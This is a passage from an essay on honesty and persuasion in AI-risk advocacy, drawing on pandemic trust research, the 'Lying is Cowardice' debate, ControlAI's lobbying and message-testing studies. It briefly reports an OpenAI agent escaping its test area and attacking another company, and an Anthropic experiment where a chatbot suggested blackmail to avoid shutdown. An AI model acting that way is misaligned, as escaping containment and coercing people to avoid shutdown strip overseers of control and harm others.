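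The vague messages in Petersen's experiments hid the drawbacks of something the authorities wanted people to accept, and nobody exaggerated a threat. The results should therefore worry officials who play down a danger more than campaigners who exaggerate one. An advocate for an AI safety bill would be hiding drawbacks in the same way if she glossed over what it would cost small companies.

Officials also worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or were told that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

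Across the first four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using vague words instead lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding a range did not measurably reduce their trust in the figure or the statisticians.

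AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, written for a group that studies the future of AI, concludes that it is fine to give the public uncertainty in numbers. That is probably right for official statistics but less certain for estimates of extinction risk. The unemployment range was within about 5 percent of the central figure, while the researcher who says 10 percent and admits that it could be 3 or 30 gives a tenfold range. Van der Bles and colleagues also studied only facts about the past and present, and her number is a forecast. Their results do favour her "3 to 30" over saying the risk is "very uncertain".

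Stedtnitz and colleagues tested how giving a range affects confidence when the news later turns out to be bad. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 people figures for the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical vaccine, and gave some of them a range around those figures as well. The range did not reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. Participants then learned that the results were worse than expected but still inside the range, and those who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine. Fauci could have had some of this protection by saying "70 to 90" in the autumn.

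Admitting uncertainty can sometimes reduce trust. Ratcliff (2024), in *Framing COVID-19 Vaccine Preprint Research as Uncertain*, found that hedged news reports about early vaccine research made readers less favourable towards the vaccine and less trusting of the scientists. The effect depended partly on how much readers wanted to hear about scientific uncertainty. Claiming more doubt than the evidence supports is also a way of shading the truth. In an experiment reported by the University of Copenhagen (2026), some people read revised CDC wording which stressed that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out, despite broad scientific agreement against one. They rated vaccines as riskier and were less willing to take them. An AI company could similarly overstate doubt by calling a well-established weakness in its model an open question.

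### Why trust in health agencies fell

Americans lost much of their confidence in their health agencies during the pandemic. Melchinger, Omer and Malik (2025), in *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*, questioned between 672 and 856 people in each of four surveys. The share with high confidence in the CDC was 82 percent in February 2020, 68 percent that May, 56 percent in June 2022 and 60 percent in September 2024.

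Some writers blame the loss of trust on how officials communicated. In *Breaking Trust*, Harrison (2026) compares a timeline of missteps with opinion polls and concludes that the missteps steadily eroded trust. The timeline includes health experts endorsing mass protests after months of telling people to stay at home, and politicians breaking their own rules. It omits the early mask advice and the herd immunity figures. A timeline can't show how much any one event damaged trust, because deaths, lockdowns, school closures and a bitter election all happened in the same months.

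More than half of the fall that Melchinger and colleagues measured had happened by early May 2020. The CDC had changed its mask advice by then, but Fauci had not yet linked the early advice to the shortage, and his interview about herd immunity was seven months away. His two disclosures therefore cannot have caused the first 14 points of the fall, though they may have contributed to the next 12.

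Asking people why they are sceptical doesn't settle the question either. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35 percent of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61 percent of that group felt that key information was missing. But people who already distrusted vaccines might have blamed scientists and politicians afterwards.

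More recent polls make it harder to attribute the loss of trust to pandemic messaging. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), trust in the CDC's recommendations stayed around 75 percent from 2022 to 2025. A year after new federal leaders took over, it had fallen to 50 percent. It fell from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats and rose slightly among Republicans, from 63 to 67 percent. Gillian SteelFisher, who led the survey, notes in PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* that earlier declines were smaller and slower. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) found a smaller drop in trust in the CDC and two other federal health agencies, from about 75 percent in 2024 to about 61 percent in 2026.

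Five years after the mask reversal, 92 percent of Democrats still trusted the CDC, which shows little sign of lasting damage among them. The reversal may have hurt Republicans' trust for longer, or they may have distrusted the CDC for other reasons. *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust* contains a rival explanation, that political actors deliberately encouraged distrust by presenting ordinary revisions of scientific advice as incompetence or bad faith. If so, an agency could lose trust by honestly saying that the evidence had changed.

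In three studies reported in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, Dawson, Bista and Wilson (2025) randomly assigned 2,951 Americans to read either about a source that had made a serious health error or about something unrelated. The second study, with 942 people, used the early advice against masks as the error. One group read the true story about the CDC, while others read that a fringe news site or a sports blog had made the same mistake.

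Across the three studies, when a source made an error, people trusted it less but did not trust its rivals more. In several cases, but not all, they trusted every source less. This supports the earlier assumption that if one AI group were caught being dishonest, the others would suffer too. The results may understate the harm from an exposed lie, because Dawson and colleagues left the reason for the error unclear, so participants could assume it was an honest mistake.

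### How well the comparison with AI holds

Critics already use the pandemic to attack warnings about AI. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), published in the magazine UnHerd in September 2026, argues that existing laws, with some modifications, are enough to deal with threats from AI. Michael Lind thinks lawmakers should treat AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, rather than as a single technology that needs its own regime. Whether he is right about that doesn't depend on whether warnings about extinction are sincere or exaggerated. The headline, however, criticises the alarm itself as a repeat of COVID.

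Fauci acted much like a campaigner who tells legislators that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50 percent when she believes it is 10. Both chose a number from a range nobody could check, based on how they expected the audience to react. Fauci made herd immunity sound easier to reach and the campaigner makes the danger sound greater, but legislators who found out would have the same reason to discount her next figure as the public had to discount his.

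Public health and AI risk differ most in how quickly events show whether a speaker was right. In 2020 officials could watch infections and deaths change within weeks, and they revised their mask advice in just over a month. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way, so an exaggerated one may go unexposed for years. An honest speaker can't earn trust by turning out to be right either, so her listeners have to rely much more on her record of sincerity. She can partly make up for this by giving forecasts, with ranges, about things that will become clear soon, such as which tasks AI systems will manage by next year, so that people can compare them with what happens.

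Health officials mostly wanted individuals to do something simple, such as wear a mask or book a vaccination. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear works best when people know what they can do about a danger, and a frightened person could stay at home immediately. No one can protect their family from a superintelligent AI with such a simple step. A voter can write to her representative, and a fear appeal suits a single action like that, but the representative then has to choose between testing rules, a treaty, a pause and a military programme. More fear does not help with that choice. Tests of AI messages on voters and legislators would be better evidence here than any vaccine study.

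Political support also depends on people who distrust one another. A health agency can do a lot of good if most people follow its advice, even when one party's voters largely ignore it. A law on AI may need votes from both parties, and it has to survive a change of power. Dawson and colleagues found that people who saw a source as more political trusted it less and trusted its competitors more. This is only a correlation, but the Harvard poll shows how far trust can move when people think the wrong side is in charge. If a campaign group shaded its numbers to help one party's bill, the other party would have an easy reason to ignore the group's next warning.

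## Judging advocates who hold back their most alarming beliefs

Politicians may be hearing less alarm about AI than the people who brief them feel. Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour made this charge in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a 2023 forum post that asks whether to be honest if honesty makes doom more likely. When they talked to researchers, investors and politicians about halting AI development, they kept meeting people who wished companies would stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. But these people thought a halt was impossible, and that if they asked for one they would lose the influence they needed to win smaller measures. So they asked for the smaller measures and kept quiet about wanting a halt, taking care never to say anything false.

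Leahy and Alfour considered it lying to hold back such beliefs. By their definition, people lie whenever they hide a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever their intentions. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards, or stop, if its models become dangerous enough. They claimed that many people publicly praised these policies while privately thinking that all progress towards AGI should already have stopped. As a result, they said, they kept hearing that they were a minority even among people who worried about AI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, could describe a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

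### Who held the view, and who hid it

Several people who replied said they didn't hold the belief they were supposedly hiding. One said that if they ran the United States, they would slow AI development considerably, but that without strong international agreement they would mostly impose safety standards like those in the scaling policies. They thought these standards could bring the risk below 5 percent if a regulator enforced them. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom Leahy and Alfour had singled out for the "loudest silence", replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. A third person said they would happily press a button that stopped AGI for 50 years, but didn't see why everyone had to announce that they would.

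Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations with people they mostly didn't name. They may have reported them accurately, but readers can't tell how many advocates secretly wanted to stop AI development and how many disagreed with Leahy and Alfour.

Other critics objected to the word "lie". One commenter compared the scaling policies to a minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and she is dishonest only if she hides her preference for $20 elsewhere. Another pointed out that the definition is far too broad. A person who never mentions taking a weekly iron tablet leaves most acquaintances with a false belief, but nobody would call that person a liar.

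The critics are right about the word, but an advocate can still mislead by withholding. To judge whether she has, it helps to consider whether anyone asked her directly and what a sensible listener would conclude from what she said or left out. The wage campaigner does well on both. Nobody has asked for her ideal figure, and people expect campaigners to seek what they can get, so they won't assume she thinks $15 is perfect. But she would be lying if a reporter asked and she said that anything higher would be a mistake.

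A supporter of scaling policies is in the same position if she calls them a first step. Her position is different if she calls them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, as the research group ARC did. A minister could fairly conclude that she thinks a moratorium is unreasonable. One participant in the debate suggested that such groups say both what they ideally want and what they are pushing for now. This takes one extra sentence and leaves them free to campaign for the smaller measure.

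Advocates can also be candid about the danger without endorsing a particular remedy. Another participant thought that scientists had helped the cause by saying publicly that climate change was a serious risk, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, but also thinks a general pause would be bad policy, isn't being dishonest by not calling for one.

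### Bioweapons and a senator's question

Advocates of rules for frontier models often argue that the models could help someone make a biological weapon. One participant in the 2023 debate, who had interviewed policy staff while evaluating a grant, thought most of them sincerely believed this but were more afraid of AI systems taking control. They led with bioweapons because they expected officials to take that danger more seriously.

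No official has asked such an adviser what she fears most, and what she says about bioweapons is true as far as she knows. But like the minister who hears only about fraud, an official who listens to her will probably conclude that she has named her main worry. How much harm this does depends on what he does next. If he requires companies to test frontier models for dangerous abilities of every kind, the tests may help with both dangers. If he pays for stricter checks on firms that sell synthetic DNA, he will have done something useful about weapons and nothing about a takeover, without knowing that his adviser thought a takeover was the bigger threat. (Surveys can help her find out which danger voters respond to, but that doesn't change which one she fears.)

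The same participant would call it a lie if an adviser, asked directly about a takeover, implied that the risk was lower than she believed. The participant guessed that many advisers would do this, but admitted he or she had no specific evidence.

Someone else cited a Senate hearing of 8 March 2023 as evidence. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-25*, the chairman, Gary Peters, closed by asking three witnesses what risks AGI posed and how likely it was in the near future. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led a digital rights group, left the question of likelihood to her more technical colleagues. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, said that AGI did not keep him up at night because it would cause the same harms as existing systems. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, answered last. "I do not know," he said, "and I think it is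 a really hard question." He then listed measures that would help whether AGI was near or far, including outside testing and tracking where large amounts of computing power go.

The person who raised this case thought the answer did not fit Matheny's real views and badly misled people about what experts believe. Another participant was disappointed by the answer but thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie.

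Peters asked directly, so Matheny could not claim that the subject had never come up. But Peters asked both how soon AGI would arrive and what it might do, and "I do not know" is a good answer only to the first question. The other two witnesses had just described AGI as today's problems on a larger scale, so a senator could easily have concluded that nobody on the panel feared anything worse. If Matheny did fear something worse, his answer was misleading. His critic was guessing at his beliefs, though, and one reply in the last minutes of a hearing is weak evidence about him, let alone about a whole profession.

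The researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent would have less excuse for the same reply. She doesn't know whether AI will kill everyone, but she has an estimate, and the senators were asking for one. She could answer, "I don't know, but my best guess is about one in ten," which is just as modest and far more informative.

Advisers can prepare for this question by using what some people in AI policy call the onion test. An adviser doesn't have to lead with her strangest beliefs, but a listener who later learned everything she thought should not be surprised. The adviser who talks about bioweapons could pass the test by mentioning once, early on, that she also worries about losing control of AI and would be glad to explain why.

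### Poisoning the well

Many advisers are cautious because they fear that an inept pitch will discredit later proposals, a concern that has little to do with their own careers. Suppose enthusiastic newcomers meet a legislator's staff and propose licences for AI developers. They don't know which legislators work together or what has any chance of passing. The staff are polite but laugh about the meeting afterwards. Six months later an established group proposes much the same policy, but the staff already associate it with fools. People in Washington call this poisoning the well. The participant who had interviewed policy staff thought the effect was real, because officials don't have time to read everything and so judge ideas quickly by who else supports them.

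In this story, however, the newcomers fail mainly because they are unprepared. That gives advocates a good reason to learn how a legislature works before visiting one, but a much weaker reason to conceal a belief, since a well-informed adviser can mention extinction without making any of the newcomers' mistakes. The only evidence from the debate that admitting the belief can itself damage an adviser's standing is a second-hand story about one adviser in Washington.

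If every adviser is cautious for the others' sake, opinion may never change. Suppose ten advisers all fear extinction from AI, but each will say so only after enough others have. The first is willing to speak alone, the second needs one companion, the third needs two, and so on. If the first speaks, the other nine follow. If worried colleagues persuade the first to wait, nobody speaks, and a minister who consults all ten will think that none of them is afraid. This example is invented, and real advisers might abandon the first speaker instead of following. But it shows how people who agree can hold back a view that any of them could have helped make respectable. Leahy and Alfour make the point more bluntly when they tell readers who feel trapped by the Overton window, the range of opinions that sound acceptable in politics, that they are the Overton window.

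By the end of 2023 politicians were discussing extinction from AI much more openly, and people in the field disagreed about why. Some credited those who had ignored the cautious advice and published open letters. Others thought the main cause was ChatGPT, which let everyone see for themselves what AI could do. The letters and ChatGPT's release came within months of each other, so we can't tell from this episode how much the candour achieved.

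Secrecy can also discredit advocates. In a discussion among people in AI governance late that year, one participant feared that politicians would turn on the whole community if they found that a close-knit group with unusual beliefs had quietly gained influence. Politico had already run articles suggesting something similar. A group that is open with officials about its fear of extinction may struggle to get meetings, but nobody can later expose it for holding that fear.

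### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that holding back is a mistake on practical grounds as well. He thinks listeners adopt the speaker's attitude, so an advocate who seems embarrassed by her fear teaches them to dismiss it. He defines courage as plainly naming what one thinks the real problem is, which can be done politely. His examples of cowardice include someone who worries mainly about superintelligence but talks about terrorists with bioweapons, and someone who believes the danger is substantial but says it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small.

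Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who praised the book in private had endorsed it publicly. The endorsements show that respectable people will put their names to an alarming message, but praising a book is much easier than voting for a law.

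Soares also criticises friends who helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. One of the friends concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived, while Soares thought the bill had been too timid to make sense, because nobody who expected everyone to die would respond by asking for annual reports. He thinks politicians therefore mistook it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. A critic replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see whom it would have won over. Soares granted that when he gave his advice, he had probably expected it to make the bill less likely to pass, though better for public debate. An advocate who thinks the bill would have reduced the risk could reasonably reject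 that advice, but she could still have told legislators in a meeting what she feared, whatever the bill said.

Other critics questioned how much the good reception proved. One thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. The friend who worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but noted that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025.

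Another objection concerns people who are less certain than Soares. One critic, taking the viewpoint of someone who puts the risk at 25 percent, wrote that they could not honestly say AI development "should stop" without specifying how, because some ways of stopping it could make things much worse. The critic compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently called for the end of the Shah's regime and disliked what replaced it. Someone replied that many such people would stop AI development if they could do it well, but tell outsiders only that stopping is naive. The critic agreed, admitted to having sometimes done this, and now tries to say more often that they wish companies wouldn't build such systems at all. For the researcher who estimates 10 percent, courage means giving that number and explaining why it is frightening, without claiming to be as certain as Soares.

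### What the lawmakers' signatures can show

In February 2026 Alfour offered stronger evidence that bluntness works. He had designed a strategy for ControlAI, a campaign group that grew out of Conjecture, in which it would tell every relevant politician directly about extinction and superintelligence. He reported that experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen. In little more than a year it had briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. Alfour concluded that persuading them was the easiest part, since nobody wants to die and most had never heard about the danger.

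A sceptical reader counted 35 MPs among the signatories, about 5 percent of the 650 in the House of Commons. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader then picked five of the MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. The reader found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence, and it didn't seem to be a priority for him.

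*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that by May the list had grown to 125 lawmakers, 93 of them in Westminster. About 48.5 percent of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI had roughly three UK policy staff. lgonza ranks it at or near the top of nine campaigns for speed of recruitment, but belongs to a group that works with ControlAI and declares the conflict of interest.

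Lawmakers could sign the statement without saying that they expected AI to kill anyone, and even while thinking extinction very unlikely. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Supporters also want different things. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

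In September more than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill banning the development of superintelligence (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. ControlAI had drafted the bill, and bills introduced this way very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In November Lake led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*), so the sceptic had underestimated at least one signatory.

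This is good evidence against the claim that British politicians will not listen to anyone who mentions extinction. It doesn't show that bluntness works better than a milder message, because nobody gave similar lawmakers a milder briefing and counted how many signed. The 48.5 percent also covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, who were probably already more interested than their colleagues.

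The figures also cannot measure how much ControlAI changed the government's mind, because lawmakers had other reasons to worry in 2026. Ahmed describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its test area in July and attacked another AI company. When Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the country needed a new conversation about AI, he quoted a letter in which the government's own AI Security Institute warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

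### ControlAI's own record

Alfour's post also accused other organisations of avoiding the subject of extinction, so readers asked whether ControlAI had always been candid. In 2023 its X account had carried a banner with a picture of Amodei and the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction." Amodei had put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation" at between 10 and 25 percent. The banner gave only the top of this range and changed catastrophe to extinction. It would have given readers a false idea of what Amodei had said, which Leahy and Alfour call lying when others do it. Someone who worked on ControlAI's campaign that year, and who had joined on the lookout for dishonesty, said that the team kept asking whether its claims were true, but the banner was still inaccurate.

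The argument in 2026 was mainly about ControlAI's campaign to ban deepfakes, which are AI-made voices, images or videos that people could mistake for real ones. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* records that the campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and won the support of 64 UK legislators and a coalition of organisations "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". One critic called the campaign misleading, saying it used cherry-picked statistics to make deepfakes look like a much bigger problem than they are. The critic also suspected bad faith, guessing that ControlAI cared about deepfakes mostly as a way to slow AI down.

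Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said it made plain claims: deepfakes make fraud and identity theft easier, people use them to make sexual images of others without consent, and anyone with a photograph online is vulnerable. The detailed arguments were in a separate report, as is normal for a public campaign. When he asked the critic how serious ControlAI had supposedly claimed deepfakes were, and in which words, the critic did not answer.

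Anyone can check the critic's complaint that the statistics were unfair by comparing them with their sources. The suspicion of bad faith depends on what the campaigners believed, and the critic was only guessing about that. But there is some reason for the suspicion, because Alfour himself wrote that ControlAI began with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, to get its funding started, and turned to a sustained campaign on extinction once it had raised the money. If the staff sincerely thought deepfakes were a serious harm, they were leading with a real danger that was not the one they feared most, as the advisers who talk about bioweapons do. That could make the staff liars under the definition Leahy and Alfour published two months before the campaign began, but not under the ordinary definition, unless one of the 64 legislators asked whether deepfakes were their main concern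 and they said yes.

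## Choosing which dangers to emphasise

Campaigners can't describe every danger of AI on a leaflet or in a thirty-second interview, so they have to choose, partly by what they expect to move people. That isn't dishonest in itself. A doctor may tell a sixteen-year-old smoker that cigarettes will slow him down at football, because he won't listen to warnings about getting cancer at sixty. Her warning is true and leaves him with no false belief. Choosing what to emphasise becomes deception when the speaker counts on the audience to draw a false conclusion from it, for example about how common a harm is or what a proposed law is for.

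### Being effective and being honest

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but also want to prevent disastrous climate change, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. So, he said, they have to offer "scary scenarios", simplify, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist must decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest. He then added, "I hope that means being both", a sentence that people who quote the remark often leave out.

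In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further and attributed to Schneider a sentence he had never said, that scientists should consider stretching the truth. Schneider replied in the American Physical Society's newspaper that he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. He suggested that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and back up their short statements with articles and books for anyone who wants the caveats. He also urged scientists who give a probability to say whether it is objective or subjective, and what it is based on.

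The missing sentence shows that Schneider wasn't advocating dishonesty, but it doesn't explain how to say little about one's doubts and still be honest. Publishing the caveats in a book helps only the people who read it, but the metaphors are more useful. The researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent could compare building advanced AI to playing Russian roulette with one bullet in ten chambers. That comparison would frighten people about as much as her real estimate should.

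### What the message tests found

Several groups have tested which dangers of AI move people most. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should start with concrete harms instead of extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation (a nonprofit that wants to raise public concern about AI), the agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank). They name no outside funder.

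An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The aim was to find out what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't measure how well any of them works alone. If 90 percent of people would sign a petition because of extinction and 95 percent because of jobs, extinction could still come last. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, and clumsy wording could have hurt extinction in the same way. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw the problem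 as political, so even the winning theme may not produce much action.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth, and engaging less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The last explanation fits badly with a survey by the group Clearer Thinking. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports that 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4 percent worried more about themselves than about society. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among the survey's 16 worries. None of these was a theme in the Seismic test, so which danger ranks highest depends partly on which ones researchers include.

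A British experiment also found that extinction was the weakest theme. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and reported the results in March 2026. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, the group had sought $52,750 for such experiments and promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. It also listed the Climate Emergency Fund as a recent donor, which is a reason to look closely at the environmental result, though the group fixed its analysis plan in advance.

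Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a much smaller pilot study with 20 friends and relatives and another 80 people recruited online. Each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, and 79 percent then said they were more concerned than before. The differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance. Wilson concludes that opinion is easy to shift, but he had no comparison group, and he asked people how the warning had affected them just after they read it, so many may have given the answer he seemed to want.

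The newest test suggests that the order of the dangers matters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals rated a script as they listened. The firm does not name its client or give the number of participants. The script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risk, and ended with proposed laws. In the first round, Engagious supported the section on catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing. In the second, it used the story of the OpenAI agent's July attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Engagious reports a sizable effect and credits the story, but it had also changed other parts of the script, including an ineffective argument that AI makes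 people stupid.

Hypothetical stories about AI can be more persuasive than real incidents. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier experiment in which the most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only hypothetical story in the test, and the others came from news reports. A campaigner can still use such a story honestly if she says that it hasn't happened.

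Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Campaigners can probably mention both without one distracting people from the other.

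### The fall from 67 to 36 percent

Campaigners who want to talk less about extinction also cite a fall in public worry. They say a Seismic Foundation survey found that concern about losing control of AI dropped from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Seismic ran the survey in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and published it as *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). But the foundation's announcement doesn't mention the fall, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that this concern is holding steady at around 60 percent.

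A single survey can't show a two-year fall, so the figure presumably compares Seismic's answers with an older poll, and differences in wording could account for much of the fall. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a poll of 1,509 Americans in the summer of 2025, 85 percent were concerned about losing human oversight. Excluding those who were only "somewhat concerned" leaves 58 percent.

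Surveys repeated over several years show worry about AI rising. Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, a survey of about 5,600 adults in early 2025, also found more worry than in 2023, although 56 percent still worried only a little or not at all. Both surveys were about AI in general, so fear of losing control could still have fallen. But the 67 and 36 percent figures aren't a good reason to drop the subject unless someone can find the two questions behind them.

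### Whether choosing by results is propaganda

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and invests in AI start-ups, objects to this kind of testing. In Ng (2026), *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he criticises organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. Since extinction has largely failed as a message, he expects a flood of warnings about warfare, the environment, jobs and children. He takes all these subjects seriously, but thinks campaigners' one-sided accounts of them will lead to bad laws.

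Ng's letter is also one-sided. He blames fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies spent years creating, for millions of deaths from air pollution, and mentions neither Chernobyl nor the cost of reactors. But Trippenbach and colleagues partly support him. They discuss the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose death led to a lawsuit over a chatbot, and explain that vivid cases make such deaths seem more common than they may be. They then recommend such stories for raising AI's political importance, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who tells one because she expects people to overestimate the danger is misleading them. She could avoid this by including what is known about how often such deaths occur.

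Others regard audience research as an ordinary part of communication. The forum post *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes an AI version of Climate Outreach, a British organisation that turns such research into free, neutral guidance and trains trusted people to use it. Audience research can also favour less alarming messages. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public.

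This reply is right about the method. A campaigner with three honest reasons for a law can lead with the one her audience cares about, as the doctor does with the smoker. Ng's criticism is strongest when a group uses the research to decide what it claims to believe. He suggests asking whether a group's position is consistent or changes with whatever sways people at the time. That is a fair question, but a group can honestly have several reasons and stress different ones in different years.

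A more revealing question is whether the group checks a message for accuracy before using it. In a preregistered experiment that Brodeur and colleagues ran with Canadian public research money, negative messages about AI's environmental effects raised support for regulation. Ng argues that the public already thinks data centres are much worse for the environment than they are. If he is right, a group that chose the message that tests best could win support by reinforcing a false belief.

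### Paying other people to deliver the warning

Groups worried about AI also pay popular video makers to talk about it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 percent of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

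Hank Green, host of *SciShow*, told the newspaper that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views and that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer might reasonably want to know that before deciding how much weight to give his sponsored episode.

The Inquirer does not report how the creators labelled each sponsorship, so we can't tell from its article whether viewers knew who was paying. A fellowship is harder to label than one sponsored episode, because it pays for a change in what a creator talks about over many weeks, and no single video has to look like an advertisement. The creator could solve this by naming the funder and the 60 percent condition in every video that counts towards it. Industry groups that pay for reassuring videos owe viewers the same information.

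A video can disclose its sponsor and still be inaccurate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He found another detail deep in the research paper, changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and got 10 million views. The new title may describe something in the paper, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that an AI had tried to kill a real person.

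### Whether the audience would feel misled

A campaigner can check her emphasis by asking whether her audience would feel misled if they learned her main reason for speaking, the one without which she wouldn't be asking for their support. She should imagine telling this reason to someone who cares about the danger she talks about but finds the one she fears most far-fetched, because a loyal supporter would forgive her too easily.

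Suppose a group thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and wants a law on frontier models for that reason. (The group, its number and its leaflet are invented.) It has read that messages about children do well, so it writes:

> Children are confiding in chatbots, and no law requires anyone independent to test them first. Sign our petition for independent tests of the most powerful AI models, and for a government power to halt the training of any model that looks dangerous.

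A mother signs the petition. A week later she reads an interview in which the group's director says that the risk of extinction is the real reason for it. She thought she was supporting a child safety law, though she had wondered why it needed a power to halt training, which would do little for a lonely thirteen-year-old already using a chatbot released last year. She thinks fears of extinction are silly, and she worries that halting training might delay new medicines. She has good reason to feel misled, although nothing in the leaflet was false.

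The group can keep every word and add a few sentences before the request to sign:

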